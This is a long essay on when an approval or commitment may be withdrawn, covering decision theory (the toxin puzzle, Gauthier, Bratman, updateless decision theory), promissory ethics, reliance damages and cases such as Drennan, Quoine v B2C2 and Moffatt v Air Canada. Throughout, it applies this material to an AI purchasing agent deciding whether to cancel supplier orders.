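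A causal theorist would advise a firm to change the later payoffs. If the purchase contract makes the firm pay 3 for cancelling without good cause, an agent that looks only at future effects will not cancel for a gain of 2. Suppliers don't need to know anything about the agent's character. But the penalty should not apply when the decision to buy rested on a false premise, so someone still has to define good cause.

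### Gauthier's assurances and McClennen's resolute choice

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) denies that paying and drinking are irrational. In his main example, adapted from Hume, a farmer's crops ripen a week before a neighbour's. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. But the farmer will sell up and retire to Florida after the harvest, so once the neighbour has helped, returning the help would take work and bring the farmer no benefit. If the neighbour foresees this, both will harvest alone.

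Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly, because a way of deliberating should be judged by everything it does for a person's life, including the actions it makes possible. A farmer who would keep a sincere assurance can give one, and so can get help that a purely forward-looking farmer cannot. Gauthier also argues that almost anyone would agree to spend a night strapped to a couch, with a machine set to pour the toxin into their mouth, if that were the only way to get the million dollars. Making up one's mind to drink would be better still, since it avoids the night on the couch. The causal theorist can reply that the straps work because they remove a later choice, while someone who has only made up their mind can still choose not to drink.

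Gauthier argues that an agent should keep an assurance only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never given one. The traveller's promise to pay for a lift passes this test, because getting the lift and paying for it is better than spending a night in the desert. Most threats fail it. If a neighbour ignores a threat, carrying it out usually leaves the person who made it worse off than if they had not threatened at all.

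The test runs into difficulty when luck affects the outcome. In an example from Gauthier, the agent gets 5 and its partner gets 9 if they do not cooperate. If the partner helps first and the agent returns the help, the partner gets 10, and the agent gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, or 6.4 on average. The agent would like to promise to return the help, since 6.4 is more than 5. But after bad luck it would be better off never having promised, so the most it can sincerely offer is to help if its luck is good. That offer gives the partner only 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and the partner declines it to keep the 9.

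Gauthier's solution is to assess a whole policy of giving assurances. An agent may lose from one assurance and still be better off than if it had no such policy. Averaging 6.4 is better than 5, so the unlucky agent has a reason to help. He adds that no policy can justify an act that loses more than the policy has gained or can be expected to gain, a limit he applies to what he calls apocalyptic threats. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent could honour an order that lost some money because the firm's general reliability was worth more. It could not use that argument to justify installing parts that would destroy the firm.

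*Bombs and Coconuts* (Parfit, 2001) illustrates the risk of disaster with a case in which ignoring a threat gets both parties killed. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat could be rational if the disposition to ignore threats had been a good bet. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. On this revised view, learning that a commitment has failed can be a reason to drop it.

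Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and then carries it out even if it would now rank the options differently. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) argues that standard theory reduces rules to mere maxims and so makes people settle for second best. In an earlier book, he treated the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem between a person's present and future selves. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice is optimal. This is hard to accept in the toxin case, because the later self already has the money.

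### Bratman on leaving intentions alone

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives a more modest reason for sticking to decisions. Time for deliberation is limited, and people need to coordinate with each other and with their own future plans. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may arrive and find that tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might lead them to the concert, but it takes time and could disrupt their other arrangements. If switching would gain them 2 units of value and reconsidering would lose them 3, they should not reconsider, even though they would switch if they did.

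People rarely make this calculation, so Bratman evaluates habits of reconsidering by how well they serve someone's aims in the long run. Other people judge these habits too, and are more willing to make plans with a friend who seldom cancels lunch. Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) likewise bases planning on limited time and the need for predictability. Predictability matters more than limited time for a language model, which needs little time to reconsider.

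The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised an objection to justifying rules by their consequences. Suppose that keeping promises generally does good, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the promise merely because of the rule. Bratman agrees that this objection has force. In his account, habits decide only the cases that are not obvious. If someone can plainly see that changing course would be worth the trouble, and has no special reason to distrust their judgement, they must reconsider. Bratman therefore disagrees with McClennen and would not drink the toxin.

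Bratman's account gives the purchasing agent good reason to ignore small changes and weak rumours, but less reason to ignore a better offer. If the agent can see that cancelling would gain it 2 and that nobody would ever find out, the account leaves it free to reconsider. An honest supplier's sunk costs count only if the agent cares about them.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers temptation more directly. A person has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner, because two would ruin the evening's work, but briefly prefers a second when a waiter offers it. Bratman thinks a present preference normally outweighs an old policy, and that following the policy anyway would be "policy worship". But this preference may not outweigh the policy if the person knows they would later regret giving in and be glad they had held out. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare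 (2009) set out both conditions and raise the question of whether they help with the toxin. They do not seem to, because by evening a person who has not drunk the toxin has a million dollars and no illness to regret.

The appeal to regret works better for a firm that will deal with suppliers again. Such a firm may regret cancelling an order to gain 2 if suppliers later avoid it, but it will probably be glad that it cancelled an order for unsafe parts. In a single transaction with no witnesses, it might regret neither cancellation. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, focuses instead on regret at having trusted one's earlier intention. This is a promising test for authorizations because a forged certificate shows that the original decision rested on a mistake, while a rival's new offer usually does not.

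Bratman also suggested that designers of artificial agents could go further than people should, by building in whatever rule of reconsideration works best overall, even if it sometimes makes the system stick to an obviously inferior plan. The designer would not be reasoning in two incompatible ways, as Smart's rule-follower was. But Bratman wrote this in 1992 about planning software. A language model can reason about why it has a rule and whether that reason applies in the current case, so it may face Smart's objection much as a person does.

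### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, extends the idea of judging policies. Here a policy assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe. The agent picks the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to its current situation. The traveller pays because travellers with a policy of paying get home. In Gauthier's game, the agent returns the help even after bad luck because promising to do so was worth 6.4 in advance, compared with 5 for not promising.

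An updateless agent still uses evidence. Its policy can be to cancel an order if the certifying body disowns the certificate and to keep it if a rival offers a lower price. Kydland and Prescott likewise note that a plan can consist of decisions that depend on what people observe. But learning which situation it is in does not lead the updateless agent to choose a different policy. The causal decision theorist replies that the agent should choose again at that point, since it now knows more. Gauthier's final position lies between the two, because he lets the agent abandon a policy that has done it more harm than good.

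Choosing in advance works badly if the agent knows little at the time. It can also encourage a race to commit, a problem that Daniel Kokotajlo described in 2019. Suppose two agents are dividing a profit of 10 and will get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If one can show that it has committed to demanding 8, the other does best to accept 2. Each therefore gains by committing first, preferably before learning anything that might weaken its resolve. If both rush to demand 8, they get nothing, and they will have fixed their policies when they knew least about each other.

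One proposed remedy is to make early commitments unprofitable. An agent that thinks an even split is fair could accept a demand for 8 out of 10 only 60% of the time. The other side would then get 4.8 on average, less than the 5 it would get by asking for half. But the agent loses the remaining 2 whenever it refuses, and two agents with different ideas of fairness may still end up with nothing. Another remedy is to let the agent revise a commitment when it learns of a possibility it had never considered. This reduces the damage from ignorance, but it also gives the other side a reason to raise such possibilities just to get the commitment revised.

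A purchasing agent can often avoid the problem by waiting to commit until the supplier is ready to buy materials. The commitment is useful because the supplier needs assurance before that purchase, so the agent gains little by committing earlier and can use the time to check the certificate.

### False premises and better offers

In the toxin puzzle, nothing unexpected happens between midnight and the afternoon. As Bratman notes, the person knows all along what the choice will be like. The puzzle therefore concerns a plan that the person no longer benefits from carrying out, and is not a reason to ignore evidence that the plan rested on an error. In Kavka's story, the person's spouse, a biochemist, confirms that the toxin does no lasting harm. If the spouse calls in the morning to say that it causes permanent paralysis, the person can refuse to drink it without being irresolute, because they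 intended to accept only a day's illness. Similarly, the traveller in the desert should not refuse to pay just because keeping the money now seems more attractive, but might refuse on discovering that the driver had sabotaged the car.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, build a related distinction into a logic for software agents. They describe a household robot, Bobby, that abandons a trip to buy beer when someone asks it to clean the house, then abandons the cleaning when someone else wants snow removed from a car. In their system an agent may intend an action only while it does not believe that the action's preconditions are false. If Bobby plans to cook because friends are coming to dinner, it should drop the plan on learning that they are not coming, along with any other plans that depended on it. A new request does not have the same effect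 unless it conflicts with what the robot can do.

The logic helps only if someone has recorded the right preconditions. An agent that checks only whether the work is possible would let an order continue despite a forged certificate, because the supplier can make the parts without a genuine one. If the agent instead asks whether it would have placed the order had it known the new fact, it would catch the forgery, but it could also cancel when a cheaper supplier appears. These cases differ because the parties can be expected to treat the certificate as a ground for the order and the risk of a better offer as the firm's own. They may disagree about less obvious cases, so it is useful to write the grounds down.

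A purchase order might include the following conditions:

- The firm may cancel if the certifying body states in writing that it did not issue the certificate or has withdrawn it.
- The firm may suspend the order for up to five working days while it asks.
- The firm may not cancel because of a lower price or a better offer.

Economists treat such arrangements as rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that requires the same action in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, from one that sets different responses to different circumstances in advance. The written conditions are a rule of the second kind, so the agent can respond to a forgery and still resist a rival's offer.

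The possibility of cancellation also affects who accepts the order. An honest supplier knows that its certificate is genuine, so it can expect cancellation to be rare. A forger has the same costs and prices, but if the certifying body would expose 80% of forgeries before payment, its expected profit is 10 − 30 × 0.80, or −14, and it should look for a less careful buyer. If the agent never revoked, the forger would make a profit of 10.

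A condition can still harm the counterparty when it is called a "premise". In Gauthier's game, the partner turned down an assurance that failed 20% of the time because it could get 9 without cooperating and 10 from certain cooperation. It would accept a failure rate below 10%, whatever caused the failures. A false premise is a better ground for revoking than a small price change mainly because it is usually rarer and revoking prevents more harm. If half of a firm's orders rested on false premises, suppliers would avoid the firm however honestly it explained each cancellation.

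### Where stated conditions fail

The listed conditions may not cover what goes wrong. Suppose the certificate is genuine, but a laboratory finds that the alloy specified in the order releases a poisonous gas when heated. If the agent follows the list strictly, it will let the firm install dangerous parts. If it may also cancel for "any other serious reason", it might treat a rival's offer as one. Gauthier acknowledges a version of this difficulty in a footnote, where he notes that an unexpected side effect can make an agent worse off for having given an assurance, even though the assurance brought the benefit it hoped for. He thinks his account of policies can deal with such cases but does not work out how.

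A limited emergency clause is a reasonable compromise. It could cover physical danger but not cost, and require someone other than the purchasing agent to approve its use. In the reliance game, false premises already lead to revocation in 5% of orders. If the clause led to revocation in another 10%, the supplier's expected profit would fall from 8.5 to 5.5 and it would still take part, but it would not if the clause led to revocation in another 29%. Bratman's exception for obvious cases also supports such a clause, provided that the agent has no reason to distrust its judgement, as it would if it had just received a better offer.

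A condition for revoking also fails if the supplier cannot tell whether it has been met. An agent with a better offer might claim to doubt the certificate. Suppose it used this excuse for a share f of the 35 better offers in every 100 orders. The probability of revocation would be 0.05 + 0.35f, which passes one third when f is about 0.81. Suppliers would therefore tolerate a good deal of cheating at these prices, but less if their margins were thinner. The philosophical cases avoid this problem by assuming that the traveller cannot lie, and that Gauthier's farmer is a poor deceiver whose neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. A supplier dealing with software usually cannot judge its sincerity. A condition that an outsider can confirm, like a letter from the certifying body, therefore protects the supplier better than one that depends on the agent's own confidence. However, the agent may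 have strong evidence of danger that does not meet such a condition, such as the word of a credible witness who will not sign a statement.

Clear conditions can also help people who want to manipulate the agent. If a competitor knows that a letter from the certifying body will stop an order, it can forge one. The agent should therefore contact the body through an address it already has, and suspend the order until the body answers. If the firm loses its right to cancel after five days, a dishonest supplier could prevent a cancellation by delaying its reply until the sixth. The contract could pause the five-day period while the supplier withholds information it is required to provide.

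A supplier can exploit an agent's reliability without triggering any condition for revocation. If it knows that the agent ignores small disadvantages, it can deliver each batch a day late or slightly below the agreed quality. An agent that judges each incident separately may never find one worth acting on. The agent could state in advance that it will count incidents together, for example by reserving the right to end the arrangement after three late deliveries in a year, though the supplier may then choose to be late twice a year.

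## What ethics and law say about those who relied

If a firm cancels an order after the supplier has bought materials, the supplier is worse off than if the firm had never ordered. Philosophers and judges widely accept that this gives the firm a reason to keep the order or pay for the loss. They disagree about whether the supplier has any claim before it spends money, and about how much the firm should pay.

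### Whether an approval binds before anyone acts on it

In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) describes two explanations of why people should keep promises. One is that promising is a social practice, and people should follow its rules because the practice is useful or because it would be unfair not to. The other is that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

T. M. Scanlon defends a version of the second explanation in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He begins with a duty to prevent losses. Someone who has led another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss that person would suffer if it doesn't happen. A timely warning may be enough. He then argues for a stronger duty of fidelity, which arises when one person knows that another wants to be assured of something and deliberately gives that assurance, and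 both understand this. The first person must then do what they said, unless the other consents to a change or there is some special justification. A warning is no longer enough, because people want assurance for its own sake as well as for planning. For example, someone whose friend has promised to keep a secret has good reason to want the promise kept, even if they do nothing differently because of it.

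The philosopher David Owens thinks that people often want the authority to decide what someone else will do, as well as information about it, and that promises serve this interest in authority. If a colleague promises me a lift home, I get to decide whether the colleague may leave without me. The colleague wrongs me by breaking the promise, even if I never expected the lift and lose nothing by missing it.

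Suppose a supplier accepts an order, trusts the firm and plans to buy materials tomorrow. Scanlon and Owens would both say that the firm already has an obligation, whereas under a theory based only on reliance losses, the firm could cancel today and owe nothing. Now suppose the supplier accepts the order but has seen this firm cancel so often that it expects another cancellation and buys nothing. On Scanlon's view, it is hard to see what assurance the firm has given, so the firm may be free to cancel. On Owens's view, the supplier gained authority over the order when it accepted the promise, and the firm needs its permission to cancel.

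The distrustful supplier is a problem for Scanlon, because a firm should not escape its obligations by becoming known for breaking them. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity, but objects that his account wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. Encarnacion proposes a modified version that keeps the emphasis on assurance. Owens avoids the problem, but has to explain why authority matters when nobody has any use for it.

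An agent can often avoid the dispute by asking the supplier to release the firm from its promise. A supplier that has bought nothing may readily agree. The agent could also ask a customer for a release if a chat agent had promised that customer a refund. A bare permission usually contains no promise, so the agent can withdraw it without a release.

### Three ways to measure what the firm owes

Lawyers usually describe the supplier's claim in terms that Lon Fuller and William Perdue introduced in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936). Suppose the price of an order is 30 and the supplier has spent 20 on materials, the job's only expense. It has delivered a first batch worth 6 to the firm, and the remaining materials have no other use. The firm cancels before paying anything.

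| Interest | Aim of the payment | Payment | Supplier's final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The firm gives up what it gained from the supplier | 6 | −14 |
| Reliance | The supplier returns to where it was before the order | 20 | 0 |
| Expectation | The supplier ends up where it would be if the firm had kept the order | 30 | 10 |

Fuller and Perdue thought the restitution interest was the strongest, since the firm would otherwise profit from the supplier's loss. They were puzzled that courts routinely award the expectation interest, which gives the supplier a profit it never had. Part of their explanation was that reliance losses are hard to prove, especially lost opportunities. If the supplier had turned down another job that would have earned it 10, its full reliance loss would also be 30. Awarding the expectation interest is a simpler way to cover such losses, and it encourages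 people to rely on agreements.

The supplier cannot increase its claim by ignoring a cancellation. In *Rockingham County v. Luten Bridge Co.* (1929), a North Carolina county told a builder to stop work on a bridge after the builder had spent about $1,900. The builder finished the bridge anyway and sued for about $18,300. A federal appeals court held that the builder could recover its costs up to the cancellation and its lost profit, but not what it spent afterward. An agent that cancels promptly and clearly therefore limits what its principal owes, even if the cancellation is a breach of contract.

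What the firm owes also depends on the supplier's conduct. If the supplier forged its safety certificate to win the order, the firm can generally undo the contract for misrepresentation and will not owe the supplier its lost profit. This supports leaving a dishonest supplier's loss out of the revocation threshold. If the firm's own design failed a stress test, the supplier is innocent and the firm will normally have to pay unless the contract puts that risk on the supplier.

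### Withdrawing an offer that someone has used

Agents also send quotes and bids, which are offers that nobody has accepted yet. Under the traditional common-law rule, the person who makes an offer may withdraw it at any time before acceptance. Two American cases about construction bids reached opposite results when a contractor had already used the offer.

In *James Baird Co. v. Gimbel Bros.* (1933), Gimbel, a New York merchant, offered linoleum to contractors who were likely to bid on a public building in Pennsylvania. An employee had underestimated the amount needed by about half. Gimbel discovered the error and telegraphed a withdrawal, but Baird submitted a bid based on the low price before the telegram arrived. Baird won the contract and then tried to accept the linoleum offer. Judge Learned Hand held that it was too late, because using the price in a bid was not acceptance. Baird could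 still have bought its linoleum elsewhere, so Hand saw no reason to bind Gimbel.

In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958), Star Paving telephoned a bid of $7,131.60 for the paving at a California school, and Drennan, a general contractor, used it in his own successful bid for the whole project. The next day, Star told him it had made a mistake and would not do the work for less than $15,000. Drennan hired another company for $10,948.60. Justice Roger Traynor held that because Star had reason to expect Drennan to rely on its bid, it had implicitly promised to keep the offer open long enough for him to accept after winning the job. Star had to pay the $3,817 difference between its bid and the other company's price.

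Traynor limited the rule in ways that would matter to an automated bidder. Star could have stated that its bid was revocable. Drennan could not have kept the offer open while he looked for a lower price, and he would have lost if he had reason to know that the bid was a mistake. Paving bids in that area commonly varied so much that a low one was not suspicious. A contractor could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on an agent's bid of one hundredth of the usual price.

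For international sales of goods, Article 16 of the 1980 UN sales convention combines both approaches. It lets a seller revoke an offer if the revocation reaches the buyer before the buyer sends an acceptance. But the seller cannot revoke an offer that indicates it is irrevocable, for example by setting a fixed time for acceptance, or one that the buyer reasonably treated as irrevocable and acted on. An agent can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in each quote how long it lasts and whether the firm may withdraw it sooner.

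### Why full compensation can encourage too much reliance

Everyone may be better off if the firm cancels and compensates the supplier. Suppose the supplier has spent 12 of the 20 it needs for materials when the firm abandons the product. Finishing the order would waste another 8 on parts that nobody wants. If the firm cancels and pays 22, the supplier still makes its profit of 10, and the firm saves 8 compared with paying the full price of 30. Economists call this an efficient breach.

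The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that people normally think it wrong to break a promise just because paying compensation is cheaper. The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell replied in *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?* (2006) that contracts rarely say what should happen in every situation. He argues that a breach with full compensation need not be wrong if the parties would have agreed in advance to excuse performance. Owens could answer that the decision still belonged to the supplier. In practice, a supplier may never recover its legal costs or the time its managers spend on a dispute, so an agent that treats court-awarded damages as the whole cost of cancelling will cancel too often.

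Full compensation can also encourage wasteful spending, as Shavell modelled in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980). Suppose the supplier can buy a special tool for 8 that will save it 10 if the order goes ahead and is worthless otherwise. If there is a 30% chance that the firm will have good reason to cancel, the expected saving is only 7, so buying the tool is wasteful. But if the firm must pay the supplier's full expected profit after a cancellation, the supplier gains 10 from the tool either way, so it buys the tool.

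Shavell found that compensating only reliance losses encourages even more spending, because the supplier gets its money back after a cancellation but makes a profit only if the order goes ahead. Each extra dollar the supplier spends also makes cancelling more expensive for the firm. A fixed cancellation fee works better in this example because the supplier receives the same fee whether or not it buys the tool. The tool costs 8 and has an expected saving of 7, so the supplier does not buy it. Researchers have also tried cancellation penalties between software agents.

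Too little protection, by contrast, leads people to invest too little. *Delegation Rights* models users and developers who adapt their work to a digital platform that can later shut out their AI agents. They hold back because the platform can use this threat to claim more of the gains after they have invested. The paper proposes protecting access for agents that meet a verifiable safety standard. A purchasing agent could similarly promise a cancellation fee to suppliers that, before buying materials, prove their certificates are genuine.

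### When the counterparty has not heard

The doctrine of apparent authority can bind a firm to an order its agent placed after losing permission to do so. It protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably hold that belief. Disabling the agent's password does not end it, so the firm should also tell suppliers who have dealt with the agent that it has revoked the agent's permission.

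Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a supplier cannot rely only on a program's claim to represent a firm, because its belief in the program's authority must rest on the firm's own words or conduct. But if the firm has let its agent manage orders with that supplier for a year, a secret spending limit will probably not protect the firm.

The same reasoning should apply to revocations. Suppose the firm allows only its legal department to cancel orders, but the supplier has seen the firm's agent cancel several and the firm has never objected. If the agent cancels another and the supplier resells the materials, the firm will have difficulty insisting on delivery. A human employee who exceeded their authority might have to repay the firm. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the firm would bear the loss unless its contract with the software's developer said otherwise.

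The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents, so a court might treat an AI agent's order as the firm's own act without considering apparent authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that existing technical protocols can show that a program had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did.

### The duty to weigh reliance before ending a policy

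U.S. government agencies have a further duty when they withdraw a policy that people have relied on. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal.* (2020) concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that began in 2012. It let some immigrants who had arrived as children postpone deportation for two years at a time and apply for permission to work. The department decided to end it in 2017, after the Attorney General concluded that it was unlawful.

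Without ruling on whether DACA was lawful, the Court held by five votes to four that the department had ended the programme arbitrarily, for two reasons. First, the legal objection concerned benefits such as work permits, but the department had revoked the whole policy without considering whether to remove those benefits and continue postponing deportations.

Second, the department had ignored reliance. People said they had enrolled in degree courses, started businesses and bought homes because of DACA. The government replied that the policy expressly gave them no rights and lasted only two years at a time. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that these disclaimers could weaken a claim of reliance, but not that they automatically defeated it. The department had to find out whether anyone had relied on the policy, decide how significant that reliance was and weigh it against other concerns. For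 example, it might have set later end dates for people in the middle of a degree or a course of medical treatment. It did not have to adopt any such measure, and could still have concluded that ending the programme was more important.

The dissenters thought an unlawful programme should simply stop. Later commentators disagree about the decision's wider effects. Vester, in *Turning Square Corners*, welcomes the fact that courts now look more closely at policy changes that harm a policy's beneficiaries. *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests* (2026) warns that the decision has invited "potentially activist" review.

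The ruling does not apply to private firms, but it suggests a useful procedure for an agent that wants to cancel an order. The agent could record who has relied on the order, whether narrowing it would be enough and whether a later end date would reduce the loss. The record would give a reviewer specific claims to check, but it would not prove that the agent had weighed any of this, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for a decision it would have made anyway. If parts might be dangerous, the agent should suspend the order before writing the record.

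### Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with trades that computers made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped working. Over the next six days, the remaining offers ran out.

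On 19 April, Quoine's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 offered ether at a preset price of 10 bitcoin when it found too few other offers. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back.

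Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The contract stated that a completed order was "irreversible". In a risk notice on its website, Quoine had said that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not told users that the notice changed their contract. The judges added that the notice would not have covered these trades anyway, because both programs had placed the orders they were designed to place.

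Quoine also argued that the two customers had bought ether by mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal distinguished a mistake about a contract's terms from a mistaken assumption about the circumstances. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was not a term of their trades with B2C2.

Even if the mistake had been of the right kind, Quoine would have had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. He had chosen the preset price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had not planned to exploit other people's errors. The parties had also chosen to trade automatically without reserving a right to review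 the results, so the majority refused to give them one afterwards.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought any reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as an error. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades because B2C2 had lost nothing by relying on them and no third party had acquired the bitcoin. If B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer, he thought a court could refuse to undo them.

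The majority protected B2C2's expectation even though it had suffered no reliance loss, while Mance considered the lack of such a loss an important reason to allow reversal. The majority's approach makes trading more predictable, since nobody has to wonder whether an exchange will later find a price unreasonable. Mance's approach avoids a huge windfall but would require courts to decide which errors are obvious enough to reverse. B2C2's victory was limited, because the trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself after its price rose sharply, and left damages for a later hearing.

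A firm that wants its purchasing agent to be able to cancel after a software fault should therefore write that right into the contract and tell its suppliers about it. How the test of the programmer's knowledge would apply to a language model is less clear, because Boonen chose the number 10 himself, while the developer of a language model usually does not know what price it will offer a particular customer. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have minds of their own.

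### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A firm can lose money over a wrong assurance even if it never meant to authorize anything. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told them they could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied in time and was refused.

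In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That finding required a duty of care, a misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal also found that Moffatt did not have to check one page of the site against another.

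The tribunal used a reliance measure, which aimed to put Moffatt where they would have been without the misleading statement. It accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, but because they had flown, it awarded the difference between the full and reduced fares. Moffatt would have received the same amount if Air Canada had honoured the chatbot's answer. The damages were $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were $10 too low because the tribunal put the total for the two tickets at $1,630.36, when the prices in its decision add up to $1,640.36.

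Air Canada's staff could correct the chatbot for future customers, but they could not undo the harm to someone who had already acted on its earlier answer. The same is true of an agent that tells a customer a refund is approved and then finds that the firm's policy forbids it. The result might have been different if Moffatt had read the linked page before buying the tickets, because it would have been harder to call their reliance reasonable. The outcome also depended on Air Canada's failure to give the tribunal a copy of the contract terms it relied on.

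### The UN model law and newer cases

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree on who counts as having taken the system's action. If they have not agreed, it is the person who uses the system for that purpose.

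The model law also offers states an optional rule for unexpected actions. A party may not rely on an action by the other party's system if it knew or should have known that the other party could not reasonably have expected that action. This would help a firm whose agent accidentally ordered a million parts instead of a hundred, if the supplier could see that something was wrong. In a case like *Quoine*, the result might still depend on when the party relying on the action had to know, since B2C2 recognised the error the morning after the trades.

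Recent litigation about AI has mostly concerned questions other than withdrawing an approval. For example, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim in 2024 that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it let the age-discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a larger group. Another suit, which California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether firms should be strictly liable for their agents, meaning liable even when they have taken reasonable care. It also argues that an agent's unpredictability does not excuse the firm, because unpredictability is part of the risk the firm should have foreseen.

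### Which rules bind the firm and which can guide its agent

These legal duties fall on people and organisations and do not make an AI agent itself liable. The agent still has to take them into account when it acts for its principal, and it can adopt other duties as good practice.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for breach of contract | The firm, once it has a contract | Count the payment as a cost of revoking |
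| *Drennan* and Article 16 | Firms whose offers fall under California law or the UN convention | State how long each quote stays open |
| Apparent authority | The firm, towards people who have not heard of a change | Tell each counterparty directly |
| *Regents* | US federal agencies | Consider narrower options and record who relied |
| *Quoine* | Singapore's lower courts; judges elsewhere may find it persuasive | Obtain any right to reverse errors before trading |
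| *Moffatt* | Air Canada in that dispute; other courts need not follow it | Check the firm's policy before giving an assurance |
| UN model law | Nobody, until a state enacts it | Agree in advance whose acts the software's actions are |
| Scanlon's and Owens's theories | They have no legal force | Warn early and ask for a release |

A legal right to cancel does not settle whether the agent should use it. A contract might let the firm cancel at any time without paying, even if the supplier had bought materials after the agent repeatedly assured it that the order was safe. On Scanlon's view, the firm could still wrong the supplier by cancelling to get a slightly better price. The agent could recommend paying for the materials, but it would need its principal's approval to pay what the firm does not legally owe.

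A binding contract also does not force the firm to use dangerous parts. For ordinary commercial goods, common-law courts usually award money instead of ordering a buyer to complete a purchase. If the agent has strong evidence that the parts are unsafe but is unsure whether the contract allows cancellation, it can keep them out of production while the firm's lawyers work out what the supplier is owed.

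## How approvals have been withdrawn in practice

Website certificate issuers and American health insurers both have written rules about when they may withdraw approvals that other people rely on. A certificate issuer must revoke a certificate within a day of learning that it checked the website's identity improperly, even if harm is unlikely. An insurer that has approved a hospital admission must usually keep the approval even if later tests suggest that the patient could have gone home. In Anthropic's Project Vend, the AI agent that granted approvals had no comparable rules.

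### What a web certificate authorizes

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a digital certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the holder of a particular cryptographic key controls that web address. The certificate in effect permits the holder to run a secure site under that name. The site's operator and its visitors both rely on the certificate, though visitors cannot check the authority's grounds for issuing it.

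The main premise is that the applicant controls the address. To test this, the issuer might ask the applicant to add a random string to the address's public records. An industry rule quoted by DigiCert (2024), a large American issuer, requires issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of finding evidence that they should not rely on such a test. For many less serious faults, such as errors in a certificate's format, the limit is five days. Issuers sometimes miss that limit too, as Microsoft acknowledged in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*.

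The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a body of issuers and browser makers. A browser maker can punish an issuer by no longer trusting its certificates, which would ruin most issuers. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that Google had announced it would do this to the issuer Entrust about a month before DigiCert's troubles began. Many of Entrust's failures were late revocations.

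### DigiCert's missing underscore

In one version of DigiCert's test, the customer created a subdomain named after the random string. The name had to begin with an underscore so that it could never match a real web address. In August 2019, DigiCert began moving to new software, and one path through it neither added nor checked for the underscore. The company fixed the fault by accident in June 2024 while simplifying its systems. It discovered the fault only after an outsider asked about the random values and pressed for a further review. About 0.4% of the relevant tests still in effect had the fault.

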